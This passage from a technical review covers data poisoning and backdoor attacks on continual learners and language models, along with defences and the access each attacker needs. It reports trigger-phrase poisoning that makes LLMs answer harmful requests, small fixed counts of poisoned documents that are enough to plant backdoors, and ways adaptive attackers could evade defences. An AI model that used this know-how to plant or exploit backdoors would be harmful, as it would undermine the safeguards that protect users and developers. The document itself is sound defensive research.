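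The $\sigma$ terms are the largest factors by which $W$ and $\Delta W$ can stretch an input. $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ measures how strongly the trigger favours the attacker's label, and $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ measures how much the correction favours the right label, minus the correction's own response to the trigger. In the language models studied, the correction was far smaller than the original weights, so ordinary LoRA training rarely reached the threshold. Fine-tuning with LoRA may remove even less of a backdoor than updating every parameter.

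### Poison during the sequence

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) study an attack closer to the image attacks, because the attacker can also poison later stages. They first fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on data that included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. In about 90 of these examples (2%), they added a trigger phrase and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. The models then answered over 90% of harmful requests that contained the phrase.

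The next stage was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better. Clean preference data reduced the success rate to near zero, but the earlier poisoning still made a later attack easier. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, an attacker who poisoned only the preference data needed to poison 2% of the pairs to reach a success rate of 100%. If 0.5% of the refusal examples had already been poisoned, poisoning 1% of the pairs or less brought it close to 100%.

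A success rate near zero is therefore weak evidence that later training has removed a backdoor. Poor performance on an ordinary skill is likewise weak evidence that a model has lost it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites evidence that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can restore abilities that a language model seemed to have forgotten.

Sanderson and colleagues measured harmful answers, not the loss of an earlier skill. No 2026 study seems to have poisoned a language model during sequential training and measured how much of a chosen earlier skill it lost. Several come close:

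- Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, aimed at a chosen task and needed no trigger. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and made models insert a particular name, place or year into, for example, poems. This was a single round of training, and scores on general benchmarks changed by about one point on average.
- *FIT to Forget* (2026) measures lost skills after a series of requests to delete data from a model. With a simple deletion method, 300 requests left Llama-2-7b unable to solve any GSM8K problems, compared with 27% for a reference model. An attacker who could submit such requests might cause similar damage, but other abilities declined as well.
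- *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) poisons continual learners to reduce their accuracy on current or later data, but tests only image classifiers.

It is therefore an open question whether the 2020 attack has a counterpart in language models. A test could fine-tune a model on mathematics, poison a later task, and then measure the model's mathematical skill with and without a trigger. Briefly retraining the model on a few clean problems would help show whether any lost skill was really gone.

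### False entries in stored notes

"False memories" can also mean false entries in the notes that an AI assistant saves and reads back later. Adding such an entry doesn't change the model's weights, and the developer can remove the falsehood by deleting the entry. A backdoor can't be removed this way because it is spread through the model's parameters. In tests reported in *Forget to Improve* (2026), attacks through poisoned entries succeeded about 80% of the time when the system ignored where an entry came from, and never when it penalized entries of doubtful origin.

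## Defences and how well they have been tested

Since a developer can't simply delete a backdoor, defences try to stop the network from learning it or to make the trigger fail when the attacker uses it. Each defence relies on a feature of the attack, such as a faint trigger or a sudden jump in the parameters, so an attacker who can do without that feature may get past the defence.

### Overpowering a faint trigger

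Umer designed adversary-aware continual learning (AACL) to defend against triggers too faint for people to see. The defender picks a random visible pattern and trains the network on images that carry it. This pattern is meant to overpower the attacker's faint one, so that the network classifies even the attacked images correctly. The defender doesn't have to find or remove the poisoned examples.

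The visible pattern can only overpower a trigger if both are in the same image. The defender can't tell which test images the attacker has marked, so they would have to add the pattern to all of them.

The stronger pattern is likely to override the weaker one. During training, the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the brightness of its pixel, so a white pixel produces a gradient about 33 times as large as that from a pixel at 0.03, the brightness of the attacker's frame on MNIST. Optimizers such as Adam cancel much of this advantage, but the visible pattern also has more effect on the network's response to each image. The attacker's frame adds $13.8w$ to the total input of a hidden unit if all its weights equal $w$. A white 5×5 square with weights of $-u$ subtracts $25u$, which outweighs the frame once $u$ exceeds about $0.55w$. In many networks, hidden units output zero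 when their total input is negative. Such a unit would then output zero with or without the frame, and the deeper layers would receive no sign of the trigger.

This is only one way the defence could work, and training might not produce such weights. Clean images with the visible pattern teach the network to classify them by their other content. These images don't contain the frame, so they don't directly teach the network to ignore it.

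The defender's images also need correct labels. If the defender adds the pattern to all incoming data, about 1% of those images will also carry the attacker's frame and a false label. The network would then learn to give the false label when it sees the frame, even if the visible pattern is also present. The defender could avoid this by using trusted images or replaying ones from before the attack.

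Umer tested AACL on variants of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with learners that replay generated or stored examples, and reports that it made the learners considerably more robust. A visible pattern covers part of every image, so it might well lower clean accuracy, especially on small images.

According to Umer, the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's target task or class, or the trigger's shape, size and location. But the defence does depend on the trigger's strength, which Umer doesn't list. Attackers don't have to use faint triggers. Zhong and colleagues used a visible checkerboard, which worked with only 0.1% of the first task's images poisoned. The defender's pattern is no brighter than a trigger like that.

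An attacker could also keep the trigger faint in the training data and strengthen it at test time, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they tripled its strength. Raising the frame from 0.03 to 0.3 would increase its effect on the hidden unit from $13.8w$ to $138w$, and the defender's square would need weights ten times as large to cancel it. An attacker who knows about AACL could also add visible patterns to the poisoned training images, teaching the network to respond to the trigger whatever else is in the picture, but those images would be much easier to spot.

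### Voting by contributor

*Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) proposed a defence that works regardless of what the trigger looks like. It assumes that the defender collects data from several people and records who supplied each example.

The defender trains a separate classifier for each contributor, using that contributor's labelled images and everyone else's images with the labels removed. At test time, the classifiers vote. An attacker's false labels are used to train only one classifier, so the others get no labels linking the trigger to the attacker's class, even though they also train on the marked images.

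Dawson and colleagues tested this with five contributors, up to three of them attackers. Each attacker supplied 10% of the training data, put a clearly visible trigger on all of its images, and labelled them all as one class. The table gives percentage accuracy with one attacker, averaged over five runs. The ordinary network was trained on all contributors' data and labels together.

| Dataset | Ordinary network, clean images | Ordinary network, triggered images | Contributor vote, clean images | Contributor vote, triggered images |
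|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0 | 9.8 | 97.6 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| German traffic signs | 93.5 | 0.5 | 98.1 | 97.6 |

The trigger has almost no effect on the vote. On MNIST, the defence lowers clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Its effect on clean accuracy on the other datasets is unclear, because the voting classifiers used a different network and training method from the ordinary classifier, which probably explains why they scored higher. The defender doesn't need any data known to be clean, but has to train five networks instead of one.

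With three attackers, only two of the five contributors were honest, yet accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images stayed above 92%. The vote worked because each attacker had a different trigger and target class, so a trigger fooled only one classifier and the other attackers' classifiers didn't vote for the same wrong class. Three attackers who agreed on a trigger and a class, or one person with three accounts, could win a simple majority vote by three to two. Dawson and colleagues didn't test collusion, so their claim that the method protects against any kind of backdoor trigger holds only when attackers work separately.

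They also argue that faint patterns covering a whole image are impractical, because an attacker can't add such precise changes to what a real sensor records. The same objection applies to the faint frame that Umer and Polikar used that year. If the objection is right, the triggers that AACL is designed to stop are the ones that would be hardest to use in the physical world.

All of these experiments trained the networks once on a fixed dataset. In continual learning, one supplier may provide a whole task or class, so no other contributor has labels for it. The attacker in Nguyen and colleagues' study is the only supplier of one class and labels the poisoned images correctly, so there are no false labels to outvote.

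Voting could work better against Umer and Polikar's attack on replay learners, in which the attacker adds mislabelled Task 1 images to a later task. Classifiers trained on honest contributors' Task 1 labels should outvote the attacker's classifier. But each would also be a continual learner and could forget Task 1.

### Sorting the training images

Finding the poison before training would be simpler, but the detectors that Guo and colleagues tried missed their latent attack. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds a filter into the learner. The learner has a frozen, pretrained image network and adds a small module, called an expert, for each new task, then freezes the expert when the task ends. Lin and colleagues point out that freezing an expert also preserves any backdoor it has learned, so the filter has to catch the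 poison while the expert is learning the task.

The filter first flags any image whose label doesn't belong to the current task. This step alone would catch the poisoned images in Umer and Polikar's class-incremental attack on split MNIST.

For each remaining class, the filter uses k-means clustering to divide the images into two groups according to the features the frozen network computes for them. K-means places two centres so that the images lie as close as possible to the nearer one. Images with the same trigger may form a tight group, while clean images vary more, so the filter keeps the more spread-out group and marks the tighter one as suspicious. If the smaller group makes up more than 35% of the class, and the class isn't unusually large for the task, the filter keeps all the images, on the assumption that the class has two natural kinds of image.

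The expert trains on the images the filter kept, and the learner then uses the expert's predictions to correct the labels of the suspicious images. It puts back only those whose gradients are consistent with what the experts have learned. Besides saving data, this could train the expert to ignore the trigger, because a marked "3" may come back with the label 3.

At test time, the learner chooses an expert for each image by comparing the image's features with stored prototypes of every class. Lin and colleagues designed these prototypes to remain reliable when an image has been altered.

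How well the clustering works depends on how much of a class is poisoned. Suppose a task has ten classes of 100 images, and an attacker marks 5% of the images at random and labels them all as class 0. About 45 of the 50 marked images come from other classes, so class 0 grows to about 145 images, of which about 34% are marked. At a poison rate of 1%, only about 9% of class 0 is marked.

K-means isolates the marked images only if that reduces the distances to the centres more than splitting the clean images would. Let $q$ be the marked share of the class, $D$ the distance between the average marked and average clean image, and $\sigma$ the spread of the clean images in the direction in which they vary most. If that spread follows a bell curve, the marked images form their own group roughly when

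$$D > \frac{0.8\,\sigma}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

$D$ has to exceed about $1.7\sigma$ at a 5% poison rate and about $2.8\sigma$ at 1%. If the marked images are closer than that, k-means splits the clean images roughly in half. At 1%, the filter then keeps the whole class, including the poison. At 5%, class 0 has 145 images and the other classes have about 95 each, so class 0 is just over the filter's size limit of 1.5 times the median class size, and the filter keeps only the more spread-out half, including any poison in it.

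The rule about tight groups can also pick out the wrong group. If the trigger barely changes the frozen network's features, marked images from nine other classes will be scattered, and the genuine images of class 0 may form the tighter group. The filter would then keep the poison and flag the clean images. Such a trigger may be hard for the expert to learn, since the expert receives only those features, but the false labels could still do harm. An attacker who knows the rule could cause a similar failure by using several different triggers.

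Lin and colleagues report that their method outperforms strong continual learning baselines on several benchmarks, with and without poison. They describe it as more robust than the baselines on current tasks and competitive at retaining earlier ones. The defender needs no separate clean dataset or old images, but does need a pretrained network without a backdoor. In their threat model, the poisoned images are a random sample of each task, which is easier to defend against than a set chosen to confuse the clustering.

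### Undoing a whole task

Filters like this assume that most of a task's data is clean. Pawlak and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in continual learning, because an attacker who supplies one small task can poison all of it, as in their blurring attack. They propose saving the network before each task, testing for poison after training, and restoring the saved copy if the test finds any, so that the learner skips the poisoned task.

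Restoring the copy removes everything the network learned from the task, including any backdoor, so the defence depends on the test. Pawlak and colleagues compare the network's average activity on the task's images before and after training. Let $v_l$ be the distance between the two averages in layer $l$. The test adds these distances up layer by layer and measures the angle at which the total rises from the first layer to the last. If the $L$ layers are one unit apart on the plot, the angle $\beta$ satisfies

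$$\tan \beta = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=2}^{L} v_l$$

The angle therefore measures the average change per layer after the first. Pawlak and colleagues found that this change was larger for poisoned tasks. To set a threshold, the defender takes one early task assumed to be clean, trains on it several times with different random seeds, and uses either the largest angle or the 90th percentile. That task is the only clean data the defence needs, but if it is poisoned too, the threshold could be far too high.

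The threshold also determines the number of false alarms. Pawlak and colleagues evaluated the test on ten-class CIFAR-100 tasks, 92% clean and 8% poisoned. If clean tasks vary as much as repeated runs of the reference task do, a threshold at the 90th percentile will flag about 9 of the 92 clean tasks in every 100. Even if the test also caught all 8 poisoned tasks, more than half of the flagged tasks would be clean. Different tasks probably vary more than repeated runs of one task, so the actual false-alarm rate could be well above or below this, depending on how typical the reference task is.

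If a false alarm makes a class-incremental learner skip a ten-class task, the learner gets every image from those classes wrong. The average clean accuracy lost to false alarms could exceed the damage from a mild attack.

The test is better suited to detecting blur than backdoors. Blur can change the network's activity on every image in a task, but if 1% of the images carry a trigger, they contribute only 1% of the average. A backdoor that greatly changes the network's response to those images would therefore barely change the angle.

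Pawlak and colleagues assume an attacker who can't see the network and so can't calculate the angle in advance. The attacker could still choose a weaker blur and hope to stay below the threshold, but a weaker blur would do less harm.

### What no regularizer can prevent

A separate question is whether a learner could withstand poisoning without tests or thresholds. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) model this as a zero-sum game between attacker and learner, where one side's gain is the other's loss. At each task, the attacker adds a disturbance to the data to make the learner's predictions as bad as possible over all tasks so far. The learner tries to minimize that damage by choosing a regularizer, which sets how strongly it holds on to its old parameters in each direction.

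They classify attacks in three ways:

- An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the number of tasks $T$, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed limit.
- It is unbounded if the size of the disturbance allowed per task grows at least as fast as $T$, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- It is shifted if the disturbance pushes the data in a consistent direction, and non-shifted if it averages to zero.

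A defence succeeds if the learner's error shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows. The table gives their main results.

| Frequency | Size | Direction | Can the learner's error shrink to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, by comparing tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes, and faster with a suitable regularizer |

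The proof of the negative results uses a learner with a single parameter $w$, whose true value is $w^*$. Each task supplies one noisy observation $y_t$ of this value, and the attacker adds $\eta_t$ to it. The learner takes a weighted average of its old parameter and the new observation:

$$w_t = c_t\, w_{t-1} + (1 - c_t)(y_t + \eta_t)$$

A stronger regularizer means a larger $c_t$. If the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ at every task, the expected error after $T$ tasks is

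$$\Delta + (w_0 - w^* - \Delta)\prod_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

The learner forgets its arbitrary starting value $w_0$ only if the product shrinks to zero, and the error then approaches $\Delta$. If the true value is 10 and the attacker adds 2 each time, the learner settles on 12. It can't do better because its data look exactly like honest data would if the true value were 12.

In this proof the attacker poisons every task, but a similar limit applies when the attacker poisons only a tenth of them. If the regularizers are fixed in advance, the weights on all the observations add up to nearly one, so some tenth of the tasks must have at least a tenth of the weight. An attacker who poisons those tasks leaves an expected error of at least about $\Delta/10$. To avoid this error, the learner has to react to the data, for example by rejecting observations that look wrong.

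Disturbances with no consistent shift mostly cancel out in a long average. Over $T$ tasks, the learner can reduce their variance by a factor of at most $T$, so an attacker has to increase the variance in proportion to $T$ to stop the error from shrinking. With 100 tasks, a disturbance with variance 100 leaves an error variance of at least about 1.

### Comparing neighbouring tasks

Against infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose a rollback based on the parameters. A large jump after a task could mean that the task is poisoned, but it could also mean that a clean task is correcting damage from an earlier one. Their task-to-task verification combines the last two updates in a way that cancels the effect of everything before them. In the one-parameter example, the score simplifies to

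$$d_t = \big|(y_t + \eta_t) - (y_{t-1} + \eta_{t-1})\big|$$

which is simply the difference between the two tasks' observations. When the score is far above its recent average, the learner discards both updates, because it can't tell which of the two tasks the attacker poisoned.

Hu and Duan split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks each and poisoned 10 of them, chosen at random. The test identified every attack. On CIFAR-100, where they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked learner, even though the defence discards two updates per detection. EWC without the test and iCaRL both improved more slowly, though the real, clean examples iCaRL stores helped it do better than EWC.

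The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It covers linear regression in which the attacker changes only the labels and all tasks share the same true parameters. The error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T}$$

where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $\epsilon$ the accepted probability of a false alarm over the whole sequence. With 10 poisoned tasks out of 100 and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this expression equals 20, so it promises little for a sequence of that length.

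The guarantee also requires a high threshold. For the one-parameter learner, the version that makes no assumption about the shape of the noise is

$$\theta = \sigma\sqrt{2T/\epsilon}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ordinary noise. With the same numbers, the score has to exceed about $63\sigma$ before the learner rejects anything. If the noise follows a bell curve, about $5\sigma$ would be enough. Hu and Duan prove a tighter threshold for such well-behaved noise, and in the experiments they used the comparison with the recent average.

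The test does not need a dataset known to be clean, but unpoisoned tasks have to resemble neighbouring tasks, or ordinary differences between them will raise the score. The full method also has to store about $3p^2$ numbers for a network with $p$ parameters, or three trillion for a million parameters, though an approximation reduces this to a few million.

An attacker who knows the method could poison several consecutive tasks with the same shift. Neighbouring poisoned tasks would then be consistent with each other, and the score would rise only at the start and end of the poisoned sequence. The experiments hardly test this, because 10 tasks chosen at random from 100 rarely include three in a row.

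### Constant noise

If most tasks are poisoned, discarding the suspicious ones leaves almost nothing to learn from. For frequent, bounded and non-shifted attacks, Hu and Duan instead adjust the regularizer. An attacker does the most harm by concentrating noise in the directions about which the data contain the least information. With a regularizer equivalent to EWC in their linear setting, one such direction can dominate the error. Their robust feature defence calculates the attacker's best choice at every task and uses it to regularize the vulnerable directions, which spreads the damage among them.

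In the CIFAR-100 experiment, this defence sped up learning and reduced the loss of accuracy. iCaRL did worse than EWC here, unlike stored replay in the previous experiment. Clean stored examples seem to help against occasional shifts but not against constant, well-aimed noise.

This defence faces an adaptive attacker who knows the current model and chooses the most damaging noise for it. But the noise must stay within a budget and average to zero. The learner needs estimates of the budget and of the ordinary noise, and it treats every task as if it were poisoned.

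### Why triggers fall outside the theory

Hu and Duan mention backdoors only as related work. They measure damage by the learner's error on clean data, which a backdoor is designed to leave unchanged. By this measure, EWC withstood the sustained attack of 2020, although the grey square still fooled it. The formal guarantees also assume that the attacker changes only labels, but a backdoor requires changing the images too.

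Task-to-task verification could still detect some backdoors by accident, but its score tends to miss triggers in places where attackers often put them. The score uses only directions in which both neighbouring tasks have data. If a trigger covers corner pixels that are black in every clean image, a clean previous task has no data about those pixels, so the score should be largely unaffected by what the network has learned from them. If both tasks contain the trigger with the same false label, the score includes those pixels, but the tasks agree and the difference is close to zero.

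## What each attack assumes about the attacker

An attack on a continual learner matters only if someone can carry it out. The attackers in these experiments have very different kinds of access. At one extreme, a contributor blurs some photographs before submitting them, and at the other, a programmer rewrites the victim's loss function. The table compares what each attacker needs.

| Attack | Who adds the poison, and when | Labels | Data the attacker needs | Access to model or code | Must know the learning method? | Must alter test inputs? |
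|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square or faint frame, against EWC and similar methods | Data supplier, in one or more later tasks | False | Current task | None | No | Yes |
| Faint frame, against generative replay | Data supplier, in one or more later tasks | False | Target task | None | Yes, that it uses replay | Yes |
| Label flipping | Data supplier, in later tasks | False | Target task | None | No | No |
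| PACOL | Data supplier, in later tasks | True | Current and target tasks | Parameters, or a substitute network | No | No |
| BrainWash | Someone who can alter the whole newest task | True | Newest task | Parameters | No | No |
| Poisoned generator | Data supplier, during the target task itself | Partly false | Target task | A substitute network | Yes, that it uses generative replay | No |
| Blurring | Supplier of one task | True | That task | None | No | No |
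| Attack on prompts | Supplier of one class | True | That class and a public dataset | A substitute learner | Yes, that it uses prompts | Yes |
| Blind Task Backdoor | Author of the training code, in every task | False | None | Loss code | Enough to write the code | Yes |
| Latent Task Backdoor | Whoever trains the model on one task | False | That task | Full control during that task | Yes, whether it uses replay | Yes |
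| BadGCL | Whoever trains the model on the first task | False | First task | Full control during that task | Yes | Yes |
| P-Trojan | Publisher of the model, before release | Attacker's reply | One task | Full control until release | No | Yes |

### Reaching the inputs that are to fail

In seven of the twelve rows, the attacker has to act twice, first on the training data or the model and later on every input they want the model to get wrong. Pawlak and colleagues say the false-memory attacks require this. The two steps may be months apart and involve different systems, such as an upload form for training images and a camera on a vehicle for test images.

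The difficulty of the second step depends on who supplies the test inputs. Attackers who want their own picture to get past a filter control every pixel of it, so they can easily add a trigger. Making a stranger's car misread a sign is harder, because the attacker has to change either the sign or the camera's output. A faint frame around the whole picture can only be added to the camera's output, but an attacker could place the orange ball from Guo et al. in front of the camera. With language models, attackers can easily put the trigger in their own prompt, but putting it in someone else's is much harder.

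This second step also limits the damage. After the sustained attack of 2020, the network got about 98% of unmarked Task 1 images right and 39% of marked ones, so an attacker who could mark only one image in a hundred would lower accuracy on the task by about 0.6 percentage points.

Label flipping, PACOL, BrainWash, the poisoned generator and blurring need only the first kind of access. The model then fails for everyone who uses it on the affected task, including people the attacker has no contact with. This also means a victim with clean test images from that task can discover the damage.

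Many continual learners don't keep such images, and Pawlak and colleagues' detector, which looks for unusual changes in the network's activity, is a weak substitute. With its threshold at the largest angle seen on a clean task, it caught 80% of the tasks in which every class was blurred and 60% of those in which half the classes were. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% in the first case and 86.2% in the second, but about 92% of the test tasks were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 92%. The figures would fit a test set of 65 tasks with only five poisoned, in which case the detector caught four of the five when every class was blurred and three of the five when half were.

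### What "data access only" covers

Umer and colleagues restrict their attacker to the data and call access to the model's parameters unrealistic. This restriction is sensible, but attackers who fit it can still differ greatly.

Anyone who contributes labelled data to the current task could carry out the attack on EWC. An attacker targeting replay needs images from a task that has already ended and must know that the learner uses replay. Umer and Polikar consider the second requirement mild because attackers typically know the general form of the model.

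The old images may be harder for the attacker to obtain. Umer and Polikar (2022) give the privacy risk of storing real data, for instance in medicine, as a reason to use generative replay. If a hospital deletes its scans because they are private, an outsider will struggle to get them. The attack is more plausible when the classes are public, such as handwritten digits, or when the attacker supplied the earlier task and kept a copy.

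Liu and Ditzler's PACOL gives some idea of how much the old data matter to the attacker compared with knowledge of the model. On rotation MNIST with generative replay and 5% poison, Task 1 accuracy fell from 93.3% to 83.4% when the attacker knew the model's parameters, to 85.0% when the attacker knew only the architecture, and to 87.0% when the attacker knew neither. Removing all knowledge of the model therefore reduced the damage by about four points. The two weaker attackers don't have the exact Task 1 training images, but they train a substitute network on other samples from the same task. Every version of PACOL needs some Task 1 data.

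The term "data access" can also leave unclear whether the attacker controls the labels. Suppose the victim collects images from the public but has its own staff label them. The false-memory attacks would fail because the staff would give the marked images their true labels. Label flipping would fail for the same reason. PACOL, BrainWash, blurring and the attack on prompts would still be possible because they keep the true labels.

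BrainWash does not require old data, but it does require access to the model. The timing is awkward because the attacker needs the parameters after the learner has finished one task and must alter the data for the next task before training on it begins. Abbasi and colleagues give the example of a home robot learning about a new room. An attacker would have to copy the robot's network, compute the noise and insert it into the images from the robot's camera. An intruder on the robot's computer might manage that, but someone who only contributes training data could not.

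Pawlak and colleagues describe their threat model as the most constrained yet considered for continual learning. Their attacker doesn't know when the victim will train on the data. They list the 2020 attack as needing access to several tasks, although its acute version poisoned only one. Unlike the blurring attacker, the 2020 attacker does need access at test time. But the blurring attacker has to corrupt a large part of a task and can't choose which other task the attack harms.

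The Blind Task Backdoor needs no data, but the victim has to run the attacker's loss code in every task. That code adds the poison during training, so inspecting the stored dataset would reveal nothing wrong, and the defence has to start with the code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this attack fails if the training code is clean. Their Latent Task Backdoor still works with clean code, provided the attacker has already trained the model on one task.

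Equal poison rates can hide these differences. Lin and colleagues tested their defence against BadNets, the Latent Task Backdoor and CBACL, each at a rate of 5% of each infected task. Of the three, only BadNets can be carried out by someone who just supplies data, since in this form it needs only mislabelled images with a white square. CBACL adds a loss term that pulls the network's features for poisoned images towards a chosen target, and a data supplier can't change the victim's loss.

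### One per cent of what?

Most of the image experiments report the amount of poison as a percentage. Converting these percentages to numbers of examples changes which attacks look small.

| Attack and benchmark | Share of the poisoned task | Altered examples in that task |
|---|---|---|
| Grey square, permuted MNIST | 1% | about 600 |
| Grey square, split MNIST | 1% | about 120 |
| Faint frame, split CIFAR-10 | 1% | about 100 |
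| Checkerboard, permuted MNIST | 0.1% | about 60 |
| Attack on prompts, ImageNet-R in ten tasks | about 1% | 25 |
| Latent Task Backdoor, split CIFAR-10 | 5% | 500 |
| P-Trojan, film reviews | 40% | 2,000 |
| Poisoned generator, split MNIST | 40% | about 4,800 |
| Blurring half of the classes, split CIFAR-10 | 50% | 5,000 |
| BrainWash, CIFAR-100 in ten tasks | 100% | 5,000 |

It matters whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. In a permuted MNIST task with 60,000 training images, 1% is 600 images, which is more than the 500 (5%) that Guo and colleagues poisoned in a split CIFAR-10 task of 10,000. One person could still prepare 600 images with a short script. But if a real task had ten million images, 1% would be 100,000, and a single contributor might never get to supply that many.

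In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant as the models and their training sets grew. In a summary of the work, Davies and Gal (2025) put that number at as few as 250, although the largest model had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest.

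The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* gives the poisoned share as 0.00016% of the dataset. This probably refers to the largest training set, which has 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents would total about 416,000 tokens, or roughly 1,700 each. The same documents would make up a share more than 20 times as large of the smallest model's training set, with no clear benefit to the attacker.

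The length of training may explain part of this. Suppose $n$ of a task's $N$ examples are poisoned. If training runs for $S$ steps with $B$ examples in each, the network sees poison about

$$S B\,\frac{n}{N}$$

times. Liu and Ditzler trained EWC for 5,000 steps per task with 128 examples per step, so 1% poison appears about 6,400 times. If they had made the task ten times larger without adding poison or training steps, it would have appeared only 640 times. But if training instead makes $E$ full passes through the data, the network sees poison $E n$ times, however large $N$ is. Guo and colleagues made 100 passes, which means that each poisoned image appeared 100 times. Large language models typically read most of their training data about once, so a poisoned document gets its one reading in a small dataset or a large one.

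This accounts for how often the network sees the poison, but a larger dataset also has more clean examples that could counteract it. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that these examples do little to prevent a backdoor, which makes sense if almost none of them contain the trigger.

It's less clear that a fixed number would be enough against a continual learner. Anthropic notes that the study used simple backdoors that triggered low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, but they weren't trying to make a model fail on a task it had learned earlier. In the 2020 experiments, about 120 marked images in one split MNIST task did more damage than 600 in one permuted MNIST task, so the count alone doesn't predict success there. The benchmarks also fix the size of each task, so raising the poison rate always raises the number of poisoned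 images. An experiment could separate the two by keeping 100 marked images in a task while increasing the number of clean ones.

The result matters most for the attacks that plant a trigger. Blurring becomes much less effective when some images in the chosen classes stay sharp, so there is no reason to expect it to work with a fixed number of images.

### Getting poison into a real data stream

Liu and Ditzler cite research by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could poison web-scale datasets for less than $60. This suggests that attacking a model trained on web data is affordable, but it is little help in estimating the cost of attacking a continual learner that trains on a company's private data. The attacker would also have to get the poison into the right task and, for most of the attacks on images, control its labels.

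As Pawlak and colleagues point out, continual learning gives a small supplier one advantage, the chance to fill a whole task. If 5,000 images arrive as their own task, the supplier controls 100% of what the network sees during that stage, whereas the same images mixed into a million others would be 0.5% of the data. Blurring and BrainWash are conceivable for a small supplier only because of this, since blurring altered at least half of a task's images in the main experiments and BrainWash alters all of them.

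It is harder to establish which deployed systems are exposed. Liu and Ditzler mention sensor networks, financial markets, social networks and healthcare monitoring as sources of streaming data. Abbasi and colleagues argue that large language models will have to keep learning from new web data. These are good reasons to study the threat, but they don't identify a product whose weights change repeatedly in response to data from users or other outsiders. An assistant that remembers its user's preferences isn't necessarily one, because it may only save them as notes. Companies also tend to retrain from scratch, as van de Ven and colleagues noted, and this would leave fewer targets for attacks that depend on training in sequence. Retraining from scratch should weaken label flipping, but it would not stop an ordinary backdoor, which doesn't depend on continual learning.

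The route behind P-Trojan is easier to document. The attacker in Cui and colleagues' study needs no access to any user's data stream, only users who choose the attacker's model. People do download public models and fine-tune them, and Guo and colleagues cite over 600 million model downloads from the sharing platform Hugging Face in August 2023. That figure doesn't measure how many of the models carry backdoors or how many users train them on several tasks in turn.

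The attack experiments compared here used benchmark datasets. None of them documents anyone poisoning a deployed continual learner to make it fail on an earlier task, and they don't show whether this has ever happened. A victim might not know, because a few failures on marked inputs would look like ordinary mistakes. Forgetting caused by poison would be easier to notice but hard to attribute, since continual learners also forget without an attacker. To identify an attack, an investigator would need each task's training data and copies of the model saved before and after that task.
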